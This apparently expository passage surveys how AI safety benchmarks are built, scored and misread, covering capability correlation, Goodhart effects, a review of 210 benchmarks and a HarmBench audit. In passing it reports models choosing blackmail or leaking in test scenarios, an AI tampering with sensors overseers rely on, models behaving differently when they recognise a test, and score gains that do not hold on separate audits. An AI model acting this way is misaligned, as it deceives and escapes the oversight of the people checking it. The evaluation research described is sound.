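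Tests of similar-sounding properties differed widely in how closely their scores correlated with capability. ETHICS measures whether a model recognises moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it acts. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of knowledge tend to correlate with capability and scores on tests of behaviour often don't, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation.

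When measuring calibration, the choice of metric alone can decide the result. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 100% confidence is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.10 because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while RMS calibration error, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, correlated at 20.1%. The Brier score still works for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, since accuracy then stays roughly constant.

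People misuse benchmarks even when the makers warn against it. BBQ tests social bias with questions whose right answer is "unknown" because the passage doesn't settle them. It also has a control set in which the passage gives the answer. Scores on the control set had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

### Results on newer models

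Those figures come from 2024 models that are all long obsolete, and they may not hold for current ones. In the broadest re-test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked capability benchmarks more closely than they tracked one another. The main findings held for models released before and after October 2024. BBQ's accuracy score again behaved more like a reasoning test than a bias test, and Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

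Tests of what models do when they have a chance to misbehave mostly show a weak link with capability:

- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with accuracy and at −59.9% with honesty.
- *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's LMArena rating. LMArena is the later name of Chatbot Arena, which the 2024 study had counted among the alignment benchmarks. Here it serves as the measure of capability.
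- *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), built around human-rights scenarios, covers more recent models. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 added 0.71 to the benchmark's own capability score and lowered its harm score, where higher is safer, by 0.09.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that these correlations can change with the models tested and the scoring rule. The team measured capability with MMLU and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, more capable models were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Expanding the set to 40 models weakened that correlation to −0.16 and raised the correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks from 0.08 to 0.34, but neither change was statistically clear. On R-Judge, which tests whether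 a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, the correlation with MMLU was 0.71 under one scoring rule and 0.16 under another. Under the second rule, it had been 0.85 when the team had tested only nine models.

A capabilities correlation is therefore specific to a set of models and a scoring rule, and a paper that reports one should name both. Researchers have adopted the practice of reporting these correlations more widely than they adopted x-risk sheets. For example, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 study's code and data.

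### What the correlation can't settle

Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. If developers give their best models the most safety training, capability and safety will rise together even if neither causes the other. A reader raised this objection when the study appeared, adding that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing more models with strong safety training. A co-author agreed that the correlations aren't intrinsic to a benchmark and said the method makes most sense within one class or family of models.

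The base models haven't had the usual safety training, but among them TruthfulQA still correlated with capability at 69.7% and MT-Bench at 64.2%, so safety training can't explain most of either correlation. Safety training probably matters more for behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who made them. After they adjusted for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in blackmail and leaking, and for more than half in resistance to jailbreaks. These shares are rough because the study included only a few models from each developer, but they suggest that a company's choices can matter more than its models' general ability.

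A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is any good, as Ren and colleagues say. A test that assigned scores by coin flip would have a correlation near zero. Strongly negative correlations also need care. WMDP is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, so a developer could improve the score by training a worse model. Ren and colleagues conclude that it isn't prone to safetywashing, on the grounds that more capable models score worse on it. Less capable models can also score better on tests of behaviour. AgentHarm, for example, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of the 18 models Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm and had the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks or failed at them. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) studies this problem in agents that operate phones. Across eight of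 these agents, capability correlated at 0.91 with one of the paper's measures but at only 0.24 with its conditional safety score.

More contentiously, Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should leave alone any safety property that improves as models become more capable, and work on problems that will persist. This saves effort if scale will solve the problem completely and in time. It might not, since the trend in the anomaly-detection example stopped at about 88% even with a perfect classifier. A problem that will disappear in three years can also do a lot of harm before then. The correlation measures whether two tests rank models in the same order, not whether the best model is safe enough to use.

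Research can still have value when its benchmark largely measures capability. Research on overseeing stronger models uses GPQA because the questions are too hard for most human judges. A researcher can hold the model constant and test whether a new form of supervision helps. Ren and colleagues reply that conventions such as holding the model constant are weak. Early work on how well image classifiers cope with blur and noise used metrics that controlled for capability, but later papers moved away from them.

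### Should safety researchers avoid capability gains altogether?

Besides asking for measurements, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that safety research should aim to avoid capabilities externalities. Paul Christiano, who did early work on training AI systems from human feedback, argued against this in a 2023 forum comment. He was responding to an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that progress on capabilities "is also what has let us make the systems safer".

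Christiano found three claims in this view and agreed with two of them. He rejected the claim that making AI more capable in itself makes it safer. He worries mainly about AI systems that try to cause harm. Reducing that risk means making systems safer at a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't help. He accepted that smarter systems make fewer dangerous errors, but thought such errors were a small part of the potential harm. He also thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that makes AI more useful, because researchers would give up realistic approaches in return for small delays. His examples of such work were robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Unreliable and dishonest systems are hard to sell, so almost any work that fixes those faults has some commercial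 value.

Christiano expressed the trade-off as safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration of AI, where *X* is how much the acceleration matters. If one project yields one unit of safety and no capabilities, and another yields ten units of safety and one of capabilities, the second is better whenever *X* is below nine. A researcher who cared only about the ratio of safety to capabilities would still choose the first. He guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities entirely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule, that researchers shouldn't build more powerful models just to study their safety sooner.

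Hendrycks answered him with arguments from the Pragmatic AI Safety posts. He distinguished general capabilities from commercial value. Safer products sell better, and that may speed up AI somewhat, but he thought the effect was small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Anyone who objected to it, he argued, would also have to object to talking about AI risk, since that attracts investment too. He accepted that the balance between safety and capabilities is what matters in the end, but thought researchers would judge it badly because they face competitive pressure and strong incentives to fool themselves. He therefore thought a simple rule of keeping capabilities externalities small would work better in practice. The posts allow that capability gains might become worth accepting if safety research could no longer advance without them, but in 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside saw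 more than a dozen lines of research where it still could.

Hendrycks's main example was ChatGPT. He argued that an OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, which used RLHF, had made ChatGPT arrive much sooner, and that ChatGPT had then drawn Google and billions of dollars into the race. Christiano blamed the publicity around ChatGPT's release, pointing out that Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting attention.

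Christiano himself called his 1% figure a guess, and an average over all researchers could hide one project with an outsized effect. If Hendrycks is right about ChatGPT, InstructGPT was such a project. But RLHF also became a standard way of getting models to refuse harmful requests, so a strict rule against externalities would have ruled out one of the most widely used safety methods. Requiring researchers to measure and publish both effects is much easier to defend than advising them to avoid one. This adds little work, and readers who disagree about *X* can still use the same two numbers.

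## Judging what a safety benchmark leaves out

Reporting safety and capability side by side helps only if the safety test measures something that matters. Critics doubt that it does. They say researchers choose problems because they can measure them, and then measure them badly. Better tests would fix the bad measurement, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the most important problems can't be tested yet.

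### Theory or metrics

Morgan Rogers, commenting on a 2022 post by Hendrycks and Woodside about how the machine-learning field works, objected that their approach reduced AI safety to "just find good metrics for safe behaviour". The post had mentioned questions that theory hadn't answered, such as why residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers of a network) work. Rogers thought that safety needed theory for such questions, because people have to understand a system well enough to notice dangers that no benchmark covers, or to trust that there are none.

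Woodside replied that far more research has gone into capabilities than into safety, so capabilities research is the best evidence of which methods work on these systems. Mathematical proofs had contributed little to capabilities, and he expected the same for safety. He granted that a usable theory would give much firmer assurance than trial and error, and that anyone who thinks trial and error can never make AI safe should work on theory despite its record.

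Rogers answered that theory had shaped machine-learning systems for decades. Researchers moved away from it because automated learning got better results, but this shows how to maximise capability, not how to keep a system under control. A safety method built on theory might reduce capability somewhat, much as privacy rules reduce the data available to a company. Rogers added that theorists had predicted some failures and attacks before anyone saw them in real systems, but mentioned only image classifiers in general, without giving a specific case.

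Woodside was asking for a usable theory of deep learning, and nobody in the exchange had one, although losing a contest over accuracy is weak evidence about whether theory could make a system safe. Theory that predicts failures is valuable in another way, because benchmark builders can use it to decide what to test.

People were still having this argument in 2026. In the comments on *What Just Happened*, Richard Ngo's retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems) called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI now in development. Another commenter thought intelligence was probably too complicated for good theories like those in physics. One reply was that physics might have looked too complicated for simple laws before Newton, and another was that only a few people have seriously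 tried. These replies are reasons to keep some people working on theory, but they don't point to a result that anyone has used.

Theory may also have capabilities externalities. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the prospects for aligning smarter-than-human AI are dim without a "science of artificial minds", but that such a science would probably make AI more powerful long before it solved alignment.

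### Searching under the streetlight

A separate objection is about incentives, and it doesn't depend on expecting much from theory. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compared alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and she switches to governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He gets some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. It is easy to see that Bob has produced something but hard to measure whether he has made human survival more likely. If this happens across a field,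 most people end up working on easy problems whether or not those problems matter.

Some problems are also hard to measure by their nature. Wentworth's example is an AI that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases the readings look fine, so researchers see no error to correct. This makes it hard to build a benchmark for every problem, because scoring requires a way to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Researchers can partly work around this by building small cases in which they know the truth and the overseer in the experiment doesn't, but then they have to argue that the small case resembles the large one.

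The essay offers little evidence about the field. Wentworth assumes that most researchers choose problems because they are easy, and accepts that under this model the easy problems could be the right ones. A critical review posted below the essay says that much of what it describes is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems. Hendrycks's programme also relies on the same incentive, since he wanted metrics because researchers go where they can show progress. He and Wentworth differ mainly on whether anyone can make the harder problems tractable.

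In *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says he expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour doesn't. He supports interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, but thinks researchers are aiming at "much lower and more achievable targets" than the problem requires. He doesn't discuss benchmarks, but if he is right, scores from before the turn would be a poor guide to behaviour after it. No present test could settle whether he is right, so the field has good reason not to rely entirely on either possibility.

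What researchers can measure also changes. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) notes that even giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language once made little sense to machine-learning researchers, who expected goals to be reward functions. Researchers now routinely test how well models follow instructions.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, argues that solving well-understood problems can do harm. Company leaders and officials are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem in it, so solving the visible problems brings release forward and leaves less time for the obscure ones. By the same reasoning, making an obscure problem visible is "almost as good as solving it". Dai isn't writing about benchmarks, but a convincing benchmark can make a problem visible, so the argument favours building benchmarks for neglected dangers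 and counts against raising scores on familiar ones. It assumes that leaders will delay release until the visible problems are solved. One commenter doubted this, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok.

### Goodhart's law

Hendrycks and Woodside anticipated some of this criticism. They meant their approach to complement others, so it doesn't require theorists to stop work. They also replied to people who invoke Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it. Some people in AI safety take the law to mean that optimising any single measure must end in catastrophe.

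Hendrycks and Woodside thought this went too far. Every measure is an approximation, and optimising it harder can magnify its errors, but other systems can restrain the one doing the optimising. Companies pursue profit, but they don't usually hire hitmen to kill their competitors' leaders, because governments intervene. Tax codes have loopholes because they consist of precise rules, whereas a judge can interpret a standard such as "reasonable", which makes it harder to exploit. Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that these checks could fail if one system became far more capable than the others, or if the systems meant to restrain one another colluded.

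This reply is mostly about the goals of AI systems. For a research benchmark, the equivalent of a government is an independent second test, or a reviewer who will reject high scores achieved in the wrong way. The leaked test questions and the capability gains presented as safety progress suggest that such checks are often missing.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, draw on an older division of Goodhart effects into four kinds:

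- Regressional: the highest score partly reflects luck, so the winner is usually worse than it looks.
- Extremal: the measure tracks its target over the usual range but not at extreme scores.
- Causal: the measure and the target usually rise together because something else raises both, so pushing up the measure alone does nothing for the target.
- Adversarial: somebody with a stake in the result games the measure, for example by training on leaked questions.

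Ulurmak and Kurban point out that researchers can't tell from a suspicious score alone which kind is responsible. They also need to measure the target separately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Anyone who had looked only at the test would have reported progress. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, though Ulurmak and Kurban want anyone claiming such awareness to state the exact conditions and scoring.

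### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Even people who think benchmarks are the right tool have plenty to complain about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by how well people already understood the risk:

| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns: established risks with set triggers | A fixed list of jailbreak prompts | 170 (81%) |
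| Known unknowns: risks people expect but don't fully understand | Software that keeps altering prompts until one works | 33 |
| Unknown knowns: problems familiar elsewhere in machine learning but rarely treated as safety issues | Worse performance on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns: failures nobody foresaw | Herding among several interacting models | 2 |

Testing for known dangers is reasonable, and car makers do it when they crash-test for collisions they already understand. But people make a mistake when they take a good score as evidence of safety in general. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks came with an explicit statement of the risks they covered.

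The scoring is also crude. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass-fail rate, which gives an insult the same weight as working bomb instructions. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm. For 14 of these, the makers gave a principled basis for the distinctions, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others relied on the makers' own judgement or a language model's labels, or had no stated basis. Most benchmarks (68%) test a single exchange, although people talk to chatbots at length and agents take many steps. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and treat the exact counts as indicative.

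Their criticism of pass-fail rates is partly unfair. They complain that benchmark makers present these rates as probabilities without stating the uncertainty, but Miller's formulas give error bars for a pass rate, and adding them takes almost no effort. Measuring severity is harder, because somebody has to decide how bad each outcome is.

Many of these faults weaken construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A benchmark maker turns an idea of harm into scenarios, collects a model's replies and reduces them to a number, and can lose the original idea at any step. For example, cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't show that users encounter half as much harm, because nobody has checked the scale against what happens to users.

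### From refusal rates to harm

Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for how often each kind of request occurs:

Exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Here prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. They took refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, a long-obsolete model, from a benchmark called AIR 2024, and prevalence from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations:

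| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main table swaps the refusal rates and results for violence with those for sexual content, so violence wrongly appears to be the largest exposure.

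All four refusal rates are above 80%, yet exposure to sexual content is about a thousand times exposure to self-harm content. Prevalence accounts for a factor of about 119. The remaining factor of about nine comes from how often the model failed to refuse, which was 19.4% of the time for sexual requests and 2.2% for self-harm requests. This difference is harder to see in the corresponding refusal rates of 80.6% and 97.8%.

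Yu and colleagues write that this correction preserves the ranking of models. That has to be true within one category, where the correction multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but the overall ranking can change. GPT-4 Turbo refused slightly more often across the whole benchmark than the small Llama 3 model (71.9% against 70.9%). But its total exposure in these four categories is higher, at about 23 per thousand queries against 14 for Llama, mainly because Llama refused more sexual requests.

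The formula has two serious limits. A request labelled sexual in WildChat may be much milder than a benchmark prompt, so the benchmark failure rate may not apply to it. The formula also leaves out severity, and few people would consider self-harm a thousand times less important than sexual content. The formula is nearly useless for the catastrophes that worry Hendrycks. Requests for help with a pandemic weapon may be too rare to appear in WildChat, which would make the estimated exposure zero, even though one successful request could cause a catastrophe.

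To account for severity, Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures might cost a platform with a thousand daily users. They multiplied 3.65 million queries a year by a 1% rate of jailbreak attempts, a 0.6% failure rate, a 0.2% chance of legal action and typical damages of about $31,600, and got roughly $14,000 a year, or $10,000 to the nearest power of ten. They present this as an illustration, and some inputs are very rough. For example, the 1% covers all jailbreak attempts, not only those about copyright.

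The calculation also uses the typical award, but expected loss should be calculated from the average award. On a logarithmic scale, the range within two standard deviations of the typical award runs from $345 to $2.9 million. If awards follow a log-normal distribution, the average is about thirteen times the typical award, and the estimate rises to roughly $180,000. A few severe cases then account for most of the expected loss, and a pass-fail rate does not distinguish them from minor ones.

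Yu and colleagues also built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios about suicide attempts, they estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's potential-harm burden at 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. But each model fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The gap comes from the number of teenagers each company reaches, with estimated platform shares of 59% for OpenAI and 3% for Anthropic. A health official deciding where to look first needs the burden estimate, but a parent choosing the safer chatbot could easily misread it. The scoring is also uncertain because a language model graded the replies and agreed exactly with expert judgments on only 77% of 30 sampled items.

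### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

HarmBench, which Hendrycks co-wrote in 2024, scores models on whether they refuse requests for harmful content. It is part of HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether the HarmBench score reflects a single trait, a general tendency to refuse harmful requests. Of the four HELM datasets they considered, three had average pass rates between 92% and 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The average on HarmBench was 67%. They used results for 81 models on 398 requests and counted a pass only when both of HELM's AI judges gave full marks.

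They first applied item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability that a model passes an item is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)). Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, *b* is the item's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the item separates models, and σ converts the result into a probability. If one trait explains the scores, giving each model several values of θ shouldn't improve predictions much.

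Stewart and colleagues held back a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best one-trait version typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72% (a log-loss of 0.322), and a version with three traits gave it about 77% (a log-loss of 0.258). The three traits covered direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

The copyright items account for much of this improvement. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, not on whether it judges the request harmful. After Stewart and colleagues removed these items, two traits still predicted better than one in all five trials, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. These results strongly support reporting copyright separately, but give much weaker support for splitting the remaining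 items.

Stewart and colleagues' other test compared developers. If HarmBench measures one trait, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item. The main analysis flagged 13 items where this didn't hold. When they matched models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one item was still flagged, as one would expect if the overall score blends different behaviours. But matching on narrower scores can also hide real differences between companies, and the comparison included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic ones.

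The audit applies to HELM's version of HarmBench, and the original scoring method might give different results. It still shows a drawback of Hendrycks's advice to report one headline number. A quarter of HarmBench's items concern copyright, so a model can have the highest average score without being more likely than other models to refuse a dangerous request.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer of a safety benchmark paper can put these failures to its authors as questions:

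1. What larger danger does the test represent, and what did you leave out to make it measurable? Wentworth's Bob kept going because he had results, not because he could answer this.
2. Which risks does the test not cover? The makers of most of the 210 benchmarks didn't spell out even the risks they did cover.
3. Could the test reveal a failure you didn't expect? Most existing benchmarks check only for failures that somebody has already described.
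4. How bad is each failure, and who decided? Without an answer, readers can't compare 11 exposures to self-harm content with 11,500 to sexual content.
5. How often would this situation arise in use, and would it take more than one exchange? Similar refusal rates hid a thousandfold difference in exposure.
6. Do all the items measure the same thing? Authors who publish results for each item let others check, as Stewart and colleagues did with HarmBench.
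7. How often does the automatic grader agree with experts, and on how many examples? Agreement on 77% of 30 items leaves a lot of room for error.
8. Do more capable models score higher regardless of any safety work? Ren and colleagues found this for about half the benchmarks they tested.
9. If someone trains a model on similar cases, does it also improve on a separate test? In *Teaching Claude Why*, it didn't.
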